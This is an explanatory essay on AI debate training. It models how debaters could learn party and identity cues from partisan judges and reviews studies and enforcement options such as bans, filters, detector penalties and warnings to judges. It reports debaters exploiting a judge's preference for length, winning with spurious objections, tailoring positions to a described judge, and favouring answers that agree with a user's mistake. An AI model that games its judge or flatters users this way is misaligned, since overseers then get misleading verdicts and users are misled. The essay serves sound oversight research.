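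| Training pressure, β | Speeches containing the cue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 200 | 98% |

The cue gives a speech the same advantage in every row, but a rare cue spreads slowly in absolute terms at first. A developer who inspected a sample of speeches early in training might see almost no party names. In this idealised model, a cue that never appears at the start can't spread at all, though a language model trained on a lot of political writing probably mentions parties sometimes.

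Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward scores predict if selecting high-scoring answers will make agreement with a user's mistake more or less common. They used public reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human ratings, to compare answers that agreed with the mistake and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

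The theorem requires only that a feature correlate with higher reward, so a cue could spread even if the judge ignored it. For example, a model's best-informed speeches might also be the ones that quote senators. The judge would reward the information, and training would also increase the quotations. A rise in party cues during training doesn't prove that they influenced the verdicts. A developer would still have to test for that influence by swapping the party names.

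### A formula for the verdict

How much a cue is worth to a debater depends on the judge. The earlier model of a verdict can be extended to a debate in which either side may use a cue. The probability that a judge chooses debater 1 over debater 2 is then

1 / (1 + e^−[w(q₁ − q₂) + c(k₁ − k₂)]).

Here *q₁* and *q₂* are the quality of the two debaters' arguments, and *k₁* and *k₂* are 1 for a debater who uses the cue and 0 for one who doesn't. The coefficient *w* is the judge's sensitivity to argument quality. If it is 0, the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one. The judge's reaction to the cue is *c*, which is positive if the cue attracts the judge, negative if it repels them, and 0 if it has no effect. This version leaves out the constant that the judge's initial opinion would add.

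The ratio *c*/*w* is the amount of argument quality that the cue can replace. If *w* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, a debater with the cue can make an argument half a unit worse than that of an opponent without it and still win half the time. If their arguments are equally good, the debater with the cue wins 62% of the time, as in the earlier example.

Using the cue raises a debater's win rate by 12 percentage points whatever the opponent does, so training pushes both debaters towards it. When both use it, the effects cancel out and each wins half the time, but a debater who then dropped it would win only 38% of the time.

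It could be hard to notice that a model has learned to use an identity cue. A model that debates its own copy will win half its debates both before and after it learns the cue. If the developer tests it against an earlier version that doesn't use the cue, the new version will win 62% of the time, which the developer could mistake for better arguments. The effects cancel only if both sides can use equally strong cues. Either debater can sound like a Republican, but the better-known senator may support only one side.

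### The mix of judges

In a pool of judges from both parties, the reaction *c* varies from judge to judge, and the debater's reward depends on the average effect. Suppose a cue gains a debater 12 percentage points with co-partisans of the party it names and loses 8 points with out-partisans. If 60% of the judges are co-partisans, the net gain is

0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 8 = 4 points.

Kenton and colleagues set a debater's reward to its share of the judge's votes. Under that scheme, this gives a reward advantage of 0.04, the same as in the table above.

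If the share of co-partisans is *s*, the net gain is

12s − 8(1 − s) = 20s − 8,

which is zero when *s* is 0.4. In a pool with fewer than 40% co-partisans, the cue loses votes on average and training makes it rarer. The debater might then learn to cite the other party, if it can find a supporter there.

If Democrats and Republicans react equally strongly to a cue but in opposite directions, their reactions cancel out in an evenly split pool, and the debater gains nothing by using the cue. But recruiting equal numbers from each party doesn't guarantee that their reactions are equally strong. If the cue gains the debater 12 points with one party and loses 8 with the other, the debater still gains 2 points on average.

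The cue's gains and losses could also cancel on average across questions but not on each question. If the cue gains 2 points in debates about licensing and loses 2 in debates about data centres, its average effect is zero. But the debater is given the question, so it can learn to use the cue only in debates about licensing. Coded language avoids the cancellation because only co-partisans notice it. A phrase that gains 12 points with them and has no effect on anyone else gains 6 points on average in an evenly split pool.

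### Knowing the judge's party

A debater that knows a judge's party can benefit from party cues even when reactions to those cues balance out across all judges. If a Republican cue gains 10 points with Republicans and loses 10 with Democrats, a Democratic cue does the reverse, and the judges are evenly split, then using either cue on every judge has an average effect of zero. A debater that matches the cue to each judge's party gains 10 points with every judge.

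| Debater's strategy | Republican judges | Democratic judges | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican cue for everyone | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Republican cue for Republicans only | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Each judge's own party | +10 | +10 | +10 |

In debates where judges can ask questions, their wording may reveal their party to the debater. If one language model judges every debate, the debater faces the same reactions each time, and training can teach it what they are without any description of the judge. Since some models respond strongly to party labels, using a single model judge could remove the protection against identity cues that a mixed pool of human judges might have given.

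Models already adapt to descriptions of a judge without any training on that judge's verdicts. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models tended to argue for the side a described judge would prefer rather than the one they had earlier favored, in both debate and consultancy. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution would tend to argue for retribution if told that the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice.

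The judge that gave the verdicts never received the description and was told to stay objective, so the models were responding to what they had read about the judge rather than to anything that had won votes. The experiment doesn't show that adjusting their positions would have won over a real judge of that kind, or that a model would use a party cue in the same way. But training could strengthen a debater's existing tendency to adjust its position to suit a judge.

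### Habits that training has rewarded

In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model tended to favour longer answers. Without a word limit, the critic learned during training to write much longer replies and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left the critic less room to explain itself. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit would do little to prevent party cues, since a cue may be only four words long.

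With the limits in place, the judge stayed better at telling right answers from wrong ones in debate than in training with no opponent, and the model's accuracy peaked about 2 percentage points higher. An opponent can therefore reduce the rewards for misleading a judge, at least in mathematics. However, Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

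Arnesen and colleagues also found benefits from having an opponent. Their debaters argued about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. The consultants, who had trained without an opponent, tended to quote less and repeated themselves more.

The consultants also seemed to learn what worked on one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to a different judge model and compared each version's success with the two judges. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that debaters had learned more general ways to persuade. A high correlation would be less reassuring if the subject were political, because a Republican cue might work equally well on two judges who both lean Republican.

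It's also unclear how much the opponent's replies helped. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Most of the benefit apparently came from having evidence for both answers, so there is reason to doubt that an opponent could cancel the effect of an endorsement just by criticising it.

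The nearest political example involves campaign messages rather than debates. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models to write statements for congressional candidates, based on the candidates' biographies. For each candidate, a model wrote competing statements, and 20 simulated voters chose between them. Training reinforced the statement most voters preferred.

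The trained models beat the untrained ones in 52% to 55% of comparisons. The share of statements containing populist language also rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the model and training method, from a starting level of 23% or 27%. One candidate's original statement called him a "defender of our Constitution". After training, his statement opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

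The new wording tells voters which political group to oppose, which nobody had asked the model to do. However, the increase in populist language was small, and El and Zou didn't measure party cues separately. A language model simulated the voters, and the study tested only sales pitches with real people. The candidates never replied to each other, so the experiment can't show whether an opponent's reply would have made the wording less successful.

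### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

The closest evidence from human judges is more encouraging. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Some sessions used debate and others consultancy, and the judges could ask questions in both.

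| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points. Debate and consultancy differed most among the mainstream judges, who were vulnerable to a misleading consultant. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% were still right at the end. Sceptical judges improved with either method, and debate's final advantage among them was not statistically significant.

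These results show that debate can help people whose prior beliefs differ sharply. But every claim had a known answer, and Rahman and colleagues didn't vary party cues. They also prompted the debaters without training them. The debaters mostly challenged each other with conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport, but training models to win debates can make a rare appeal more common if it helps them win.

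Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the profiles of their human judges, including their age, education, political stance and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these model judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters were also given the profile and 77.3% when they weren't. The same model without a profile was right 69.8% of the time.

Telling the debaters about the judge evidently didn't reduce accuracy here. However, both debaters had the profile, so any advantage from tailoring their speeches could have cancelled out, as it does when both use the same cue in the verdict formula. The profiles also didn't make the models judge more like the people described. The models' verdicts matched those people's 66.1% of the time with profiles and 67.9% without.

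In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) found that rhetorical manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

### Training with partisan judges

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debaters on partisan judges and measures whether the debaters use more party or identity cues. The main debate-training studies that Carro and colleagues list in their October 2026 paper used mathematics or reading comprehension. Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with judges who had false beliefs about technology, but they didn't train the debaters or tell them what the judges believed.

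Researchers could run the missing experiment by training copies of one model with different pools of judges. Collecting enough human verdicts for training would be expensive, but Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge model on human verdicts from earlier debates. Researchers could likewise train one judge model on Democrats' verdicts and another on Republicans', provided they checked that each model reacted to party cues as those people did.

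Researchers would then count the cues in debates on new questions. If a Republican cue gained debaters 12 points with Republican judges and lost them 8 with Democratic ones, it should become more common after training with a pool that was 60% Republican and less common with one that was 20% Republican. It should also become more common in speeches to Republicans if the debater knew the judge's party. If it spread equally in every pool, the judges' partisanship would probably not be the cause, and researchers should check whether the cue had accompanied better arguments.

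## Rules against identity appeals and their enforcement

Developers could ban party cues to try to stop debaters from learning to use them. An identity-neutral rule forbids debaters from claiming, implying or appealing to a political or social identity. A narrow version would stop a debater from pretending to be a farmer, and the judge would lose almost no useful information. A broad version would also ban party endorsements and partisan vocabulary. But judges sometimes need to know who supports a bill, and many words that one party uses more often are also the ordinary names of things.

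### Four levels of rule

The table lists four bans from the narrowest to the broadest. A developer could stop after any row.

| What the rule forbids | Example | Legitimate information lost | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming an identity | "As a conservative, I support this licence." | Almost none | A claim to belong to a group |
| Appealing to the judge's identity | "Republicans like you should support it." | Some effects on the judge's own group | A reason that works for only one group |
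| Citing party endorsements | "Senate Republicans support it." | Evidence about the bill and its chance of passing | The name of a party or politician |
| Using partisan wording | "Death tax" | Ordinary words that one party uses more | A pattern across the whole speech |

An AI debater has no party, church or farm, so a ban on claiming such identities removes only false statements. The ban should still let a debater describe what it is. If the company that built the model would need a licence under the bill being debated, the judge has good reason to know, and the organisers should disclose it whichever side the model argues. Most breaches are easy to spot because the debater writes about itself. Implied membership is harder to spot, since "our churches" may mean the speaker's churches or the country's.

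A ban on appeals to the judge's identity could remove real information about whom a policy affects. A judge who runs a small software firm will want to know what a licence would cost small firms. To distinguish such information from an identity appeal, a reviewer can ask whether the sentence would also give a reason to a judge from another group. "A licence would cost small firms $50,000 a year" passes this test because anyone can weigh that cost, while "You know what Washington thinks of people like you" fails it.

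It is less clear whether the rule should prohibit appeals to values. "If you value local control, you should oppose a federal override" appeals to a principle that people in both parties hold, and the answer to a question of value depends partly on the judge's principles. The rule could allow such an appeal when the debater names the principle without naming a group.

Developers can make a ban on identity appeals easier to keep by telling debaters nothing about the judge, since debaters then find it harder to match their cues to the judge's party.

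Banning party endorsements deprives the judge of more useful information, because some endorsements are good evidence about a bill. Party support is direct evidence of whether a bill can pass. Suppose 48 Democratic senators and six Republicans support the licensing bill. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so this one would probably fail, but a debater barred from saying who supports it couldn't explain why.

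The ban should therefore depend on the question. A debate about whether Congress should require a licence can do without endorsements, but debaters need them to predict whether it will. Some decisions, such as whether campaigners should spend this year on the licensing bill, depend on both the bill's merits and its chances of passing. The organisers could hold a separate debate on each and apply the ban only to the one on merits.

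If the organisers want endorsements in a debate about merits, they could supply a complete list of who holds which position themselves, so that neither debater can choose the most impressive name.

Software can easily find the names of parties and politicians, but it's harder to decide which other groups the rule should cover. A medical association's opinion of a vaccine is mostly expert evidence, but the judge may be able to infer from a trade union's opinion of a tax which party supports the tax. The organisers also have to follow the rule when they word the question.

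Partisan wording is the hardest thing to ban. Democrats in Congress use the phrase "public health" more than Republicans do, but a debater can hardly discuss the subject without it. Some subjects have no name that both parties accept. Reviewers also can't judge each phrase alone, because weak hints of party add up over a speech. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a looser standard, under which Claude should use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones "where possible".

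### Ballots without party labels

Many American elections have a rule against party labels. Their nonpartisan ballots list candidates without their parties, so voters have to choose on some other basis.

In 2001, the political scientists Brian Schaffner, Matthew Streb and Gerald Wright compared partisan and nonpartisan races for local and state offices in five states. They concluded that fewer people vote in nonpartisan races and that "voters rely less on party and more on incumbency in their voting decisions", as quoted in City Limits. Knowing that a candidate already holds the office isn't obviously more useful than knowing their party, because voters can infer that the candidate has experience but not how the candidate will use it.

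Kirkland and Coppock (2017), in *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels*, found a similar substitution in an experiment that asked people to choose between two invented candidates in each of five elections. Each profile gave the candidate's race, gender, age, career and political experience, and some also gave a party. When the party was missing, experience had about 10 percentage points more influence on people's choices. Republicans gave more weight to candidates' careers, and Democrats gave more weight to the offices candidates had held.

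Voters in real elections may have nothing as useful to rely on. *Partisan Elections and Partisan Voting* (Reece and Thompson, 2026) studied elections for the highest courts in North Carolina and Ohio, which both switched from nonpartisan to partisan ballots. Because the courts stayed the same, differences between offices can't explain the results.

Reece and Thompson measured how closely each precinct's vote for judges followed its vote for president or governor, where 1 means that differences between precincts carried over in full. The figure was 0.95 with party labels and 0.42 without them. The share of voters who skipped the judicial race rose from 3% to 23% without the labels.

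Incumbents and candidates with a newspaper's endorsement did only modestly better than expected in these races, so support for them doesn't explain most of the drop in party voting. Reece and Thompson use a simple model to estimate that 34% of voters knew enough to choose their party's candidate without a label and that 43% voted more or less at random. The model assumes that voters who didn't know a candidate's party guessed, but some of them probably relied on weak clues.

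The party affiliation missing from the ballot was often easy to find. The Cleveland Plain Dealer mentioned party in all 27 of its endorsements during the study period, including those for nonpartisan judicial races. Evidently, many voters use a cue printed beside the candidate's name but don't look for it elsewhere. A ban on endorsements could likewise reduce a party's influence on a debate, even if the judge could find the party's position in a minute.

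Without a party cue, what people rely on probably depends on what other information they have. Kirkland and Coppock's participants could see each candidate's career and gave it more weight when party labels were absent, but many voters in North Carolina and Ohio had only two unfamiliar names. A debate's judge has several rounds of argument to read, so it should be able to do better than guess without a party cue. But the judge might also rely on an irrelevant feature of the speeches, such as their length, which the judge model in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments tended to reward.

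Judges may also work out the missing party for themselves. Chris Bonneau and Damon Cann argue in LSE (2013) that nonpartisan races are "nonpartisan in name only", because campaigns send clear partisan signals. They found no significant difference between voting in partisan and nonpartisan elections. Their paper, *Party Identification and Vote Choice in Partisan and Nonpartisan Elections* (2013), combined an experiment with a national survey of voters in judicial elections.

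The experiment gave people descriptions of invented candidates for a state supreme court, including their views. The Republican, for example, supported the death penalty and traditional family values. Kirkland and Coppock report that people's votes were still strongly linked to their own party when the descriptions didn't name the candidates' parties. This doesn't prove that people guessed those parties, since a Republican who favours the death penalty may just prefer a candidate who agrees. In either case, the judge of a debate can still react as a partisan without party labels, because the debaters state their positions at length.

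Some voters use much subtler cues. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) studies ballots on which some races have party labels and others don't. Partisan voters can infer the missing labels from the order in which the labelled races list the parties.

Removing party labels doesn't necessarily make disagreement milder. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network reports that on some issues, Democrats and Republicans elected to school boards on nonpartisan ballots express more polarised views than those elected with labels. But reminding board members of the parties' positions had a more direct effect on those elected in partisan contests.

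### A statement written by citizens

For some ballot measures, Oregon goes further than removing labels and gives voters a new source of information, the Citizens' Initiative Review. Organisers randomly select a representative panel of 20 to 24 registered voters. The panel spends four or five days questioning experts and advocates for both sides, then writes one page with the main facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

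*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 of these reviews in five states, in which 10,872 voters judged whether factual claims about a measure were true or false.

| What voters read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Official guide only | 44% |
| Citizens' statement only | 50% |

In a second comparison, on a partly different set of measures, voters who read both documents answered about 60% correctly, compared with 49% for those who read only the official guide. Democrats and Republicans learned similar amounts. The statements rarely misled people. Of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyse, three produced significantly less accurate answers among people who had read the statement, and none of the three remained significant after a correction for testing so many claims.

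These experiments measured knowledge, not how closely people followed their party, so they can't show that the statement weakens party cues. But policy information did weaken party cues in Tappin and McKay's experiments, and the reviews show that a nonpartisan page can give such information to both parties at once.

The review also separates the advocates from the panel that writes the page for voters. Advocates may say whatever they like to the panel, but voters read only what the panel decides to include. AI debate could have a similar step between debater and judge. However, training needs thousands of debates, and a panel spends most of a week on one measure, so a model would usually have to take the panel's place.

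### Instructions and developers' tests

The easiest way to enforce a rule is to write it into the debater's instructions. For example, before each conversation on its website, Anthropic instructs its Claude models to avoid volunteering political opinions and to represent several perspectives where people disagree. Anthropic reports that instructions can make a substantial difference but are "not a foolproof method".

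Developers have tested how neutral their models are, though not in debates. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic but from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well. These were the scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
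| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model follows an identity-neutral rule. A model could treat the two sides evenly by arguing equally well in two opposing essays, yet claim a false identity in both by opening one with "As a conservative" and the other with "As a liberal".

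OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the rule. Its test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scored the answers for five kinds of bias, including "personal political expression", in which the tested model presents a political opinion as its own. This was among the three most common forms when bias appeared.

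OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored no worse than 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. A reviewer who expects a debater's speeches to show no trace of politics is therefore setting a stricter standard than those reference answers met.

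Under a ban on claimed identities, a debater must keep up the persona of a speaker with no party throughout the debate. Anthropic's test covers one answer to one short prompt, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can keep up this persona over several rounds while trying to win. Fu and colleagues found that some models shift strongly with the user's political identity, which is a reason to doubt that models can do this.

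If a speech that breaks the rule against identity appeals wins more votes and isn't penalized, debate training rewards the debater for ignoring its instructions.

### Penalties in training

A developer can change this by reducing the reward whenever a detector finds a breach. Anthropic already uses a related method for ordinary conversations. It rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

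Whether a penalty works depends on how often the detector catches a breach. Suppose a cue adds 0.04 to a debater's reward, as in the earlier example, and each breach the detector finds costs 0.10. If the detector finds a share *d* of breaches, the cue's net value is

0.04 − 0.10*d*,

which is zero when *d* is 40%. The table applies the earlier formula for how training spreads a cue. The cue starts in 2% of speeches, and the training pressure β is 100.

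| Breaches detected | Net value of the cue | Speeches containing it after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.04 | 53% |
| 20% | +0.02 | 13% |
| 40% | 0 | 2% |
| 60% | −0.02 | 0.3% |

A detector that misses four breaches in ten can therefore still make a cue almost disappear. But detection rates differ from cue to cue. If a detector found nearly every politician's name but only a fifth of the partisan phrases, training would remove the names and make the phrases more common. Recorded breaches would fall, and the developer might conclude that the rule was working.

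A higher penalty lets the developer manage with a lower detection rate, but it also punishes false alarms more heavily. Suppose an innocent phrase appears in half of all speeches, has no effect on the verdict, and sets off the detector 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.10 per alarm, training would reduce the phrase to about 38% of speeches. A penalty of 0.50 would reduce it to about 8%, and if the phrase were "public health", the debater would have learned to avoid a subject.

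### A filter between debater and judge

A filter removes a banned cue before the judge reads the speech. The cue then can't win any votes, so training doesn't reward debaters for using it. A penalty, by contrast, has to outweigh the cue's advantage.

A filter could delete whole sentences or rewrite them. Deletion is simple but may remove an argument along with the cue. Deleting "As a Republican, I support our senators' licence because it would catch dangerous models early" would lose the reason for supporting the licence. A model could instead rewrite the sentence as "A licence would catch dangerous models early", which keeps the argument but removes the false claim of party membership and the endorsement.

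A filter that rewrites speeches could unintentionally weaken one side's case. The organisers could let each debater see its rewritten speech and object if the meaning has changed. They could also run filtered and unfiltered debates on questions with known answers. If the judge were less accurate in the filtered debates, that would show that the filter was removing useful material.

A filter can also miss coded passages, since even strong models overlook many of them. Having two models check each other's work may not solve this. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time about whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. High agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't tend to miss the same passages.

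Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that, in cases where the two graders disagreed, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A developer who scored a filter only on how neutral its output looked could similarly reward it for removing the argument.

### Objections by the opponent

Only the opposing debater has a reason to look for every breach, because a cue that helps one side hurts the other. An opponent trained on the same debates can also learn to recognise new cues as they appear, while a fixed list of banned phrases would miss them.

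If the opponent objects in its own speech, it uses part of its turn on the cue and repeats it to the judge. Pointing out a covert appeal may reduce its effect, as it seems to have done with the Willie Horton advertisement. But if the cue is an accurate endorsement, the judge can still rely on it after the objection. A separate referee could rule on objections without the judge hearing and remove the offending words before the judge sees them.

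Debaters would then have a reason to object to everything. The organisers could discourage this by charging for objections that fail. If a successful objection gains the debater *g* and a failed one costs it *c*, objecting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above

*c* / (*g* + *c*).

If a debater gains 0.05 for a successful objection and loses 0.10 for a failed one, it should object only when it is more than two-thirds sure of winning. A larger penalty would prevent more frivolous objections, but it would also deter objections to subtle breaches, which opponents are least sure about.

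Referees will find some breaches much easier to rule on than others. A claim to be a farmer is plainly a breach, but whether "working families" signals a party is a matter of degree, and a referee with political leanings might favour one side in such cases.

### Guessing the speaker's party

A researcher could test whether a rule works by asking readers to guess the speaker's party. One group would see only the question and the speaker's position. Another would also read the speech. If the second group guesses much better, the speech contains political signals beyond the position itself.

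The comparison is necessary because the position alone already gives something away. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and that a share *d* of Democrats and *r* of Republicans hold a position, with everyone else holding the opposite one. A reader who guesses the likelier party each time will be right with probability

½ + ½|*d* − *r*|.

In the 2026 poll described earlier, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their own community. If the rest were in favour, a reader who knew only a speaker's position on data centres would guess the party correctly 62% of the time. No identity-neutral rule could lower this to 50%, because a debater has to state its position. Guesses would be no better than chance only if equal shares of both parties held that position.

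A speaker's reasons can be revealing too. Someone who supports licensing because it would restrain large companies sounds different from someone who supports it because it would keep American technology from China, and both are reasons a judge should hear. Researchers could therefore add a third group, who would read the same arguments in a plain summary. The rule's target is the gap between the summary and the full speech. These invented figures show why the gap is more useful than the final score:

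| Subject of the debate | Position only | Summary of the arguments | Full speech | Added by the speech's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 85% | 87% | 88% | 1 point |
| Licensing AI models | 60% | 66% | 80% | 14 points |

Readers identify the speaker's party more often in the abortion debate, but they infer it almost entirely from the speaker's position. The rule has failed in the licensing debate, where readers learn much more about the speaker's party from the wording than from the arguments. A rule could also help most on new subjects such as AI, because a speaker's position on them reveals less about their party.

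An AI debater has no party, so a guess about its party can't be right or wrong. Researchers could test a filter on speeches by members of Congress, whose parties are on record, by measuring how well readers guess the speaker's party after the filter has rewritten the speech. For an AI debater, they could compare the guesses of people who read the speech with those of people who know only the position it defends. If 60% of people who know only the position think the speaker is a Democrat, but only 25% of those who read the speech do, the speech contains strong Republican cues.

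Averaging the size of such shifts over many speeches would exaggerate the problem, because small groups of readers differ by chance even when a speech sends no signal. Gentzkow and colleagues had to correct a similar error in their study of Congress. Researchers could use half the readers of each speech to find the direction of the shift and the other half to measure it, so chance differences would cancel out.

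The readers should include people from both parties and from the groups whose coded language the researchers are worried about. A phrase that only evangelicals recognise would hardly change the average guess of a general sample, so the researchers should report each group's guesses separately.

### Warning the judge instead

All these methods restrain the debater. A developer could instead leave the speeches unchanged and warn the judge about party cues. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, tested such a warning on 798 American adults.

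Ferrari asked all participants to think carefully about eight policies. Four were well known, such as raising the minimum wage and taxing the rich, and four were obscure, such as electronic filing for government agencies. Some participants also read a warning that their party in Congress, like the other party, sometimes supports policies that many of its own voters would reject if they thought carefully. For each policy, Ferrari randomly chose whether to report that Republicans supported it and Democrats opposed it, to report the reverse, or to mention neither party.

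The table shows how much each cue changed the share of people who supported a policy, in percentage points.

| Voters and the party reported to support the policy | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Republican support | +30.4 | +16.6 |
| Democrats, Republican support | −20.2 | −14.2 |
| Republicans, Democratic support | −26.0 | −30.0 |
| Democrats, Democratic support | +5.2 | +5.7 |

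The warning reduced the effect of Republican support by 13.8 points among Republicans, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 24.9. Among Democrats, the reduction was 6 points and only marginally significant (p = 0.085). When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect on either group, but the estimate for Republicans was so imprecise that the warning could have weakened the cue by 7 points or strengthened it by 15.

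Their own party's endorsement could do little to raise Democrats' support for the policies, because 85% of them supported the policies anyway. In the University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, Ferrari points out that this can't explain the uneven results among Republicans. People who read the warning became less confident that they could tell what a policy contained from who endorsed it, and this didn't vary by party, so they hadn't simply missed the message. Ferrari suggests that a warning may help people who use party as a shortcut but do less for people who follow it out of identity.

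The choice of policies may also have played a part. Democrats usually favour several of the well-known ones, so Republican support for them would have been surprising, and the warning gave Republican readers a reason to distrust this kind of endorsement. When Ferrari analysed the policies one at a time, the only significant reduction was for taxes on the rich, again when Republicans were the supporters, although these separate tests had much less data. If this explanation is right, the warning worked best on endorsements from unexpected supporters. Such endorsements can be the most informative kind, so a judge who heeded the warning might become less partisan without becoming more accurate.

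A warning has practical advantages over a ban. It needs no detector, leaves true endorsements in the debate, and can't distort an argument. But the debater still gains from using the cue. If a warning cut a cue's value by 45%, as it did for Republicans who read about Republican support, a reward of 0.04 would fall to 0.022. Under the earlier formula, a cue that began in 2% of speeches would spread to 16% at a training pressure of 100, compared with 53% without the warning. At a pressure of 200, it would still reach 62%.

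The experiment gave people one sentence about each policy and no arguments, so the warning could have a larger or smaller effect on people judging a debate. Researchers could test this by giving the warning to a random half of the judges and filtering a random half of the debates. If the warning made no difference to judges of filtered debates, the filter would probably have removed most of the cues that a warning can counter. If the warning still brought Democratic and Republican judges closer together, then probably either some cues got through the filter or the judges were inferring the party themselves.
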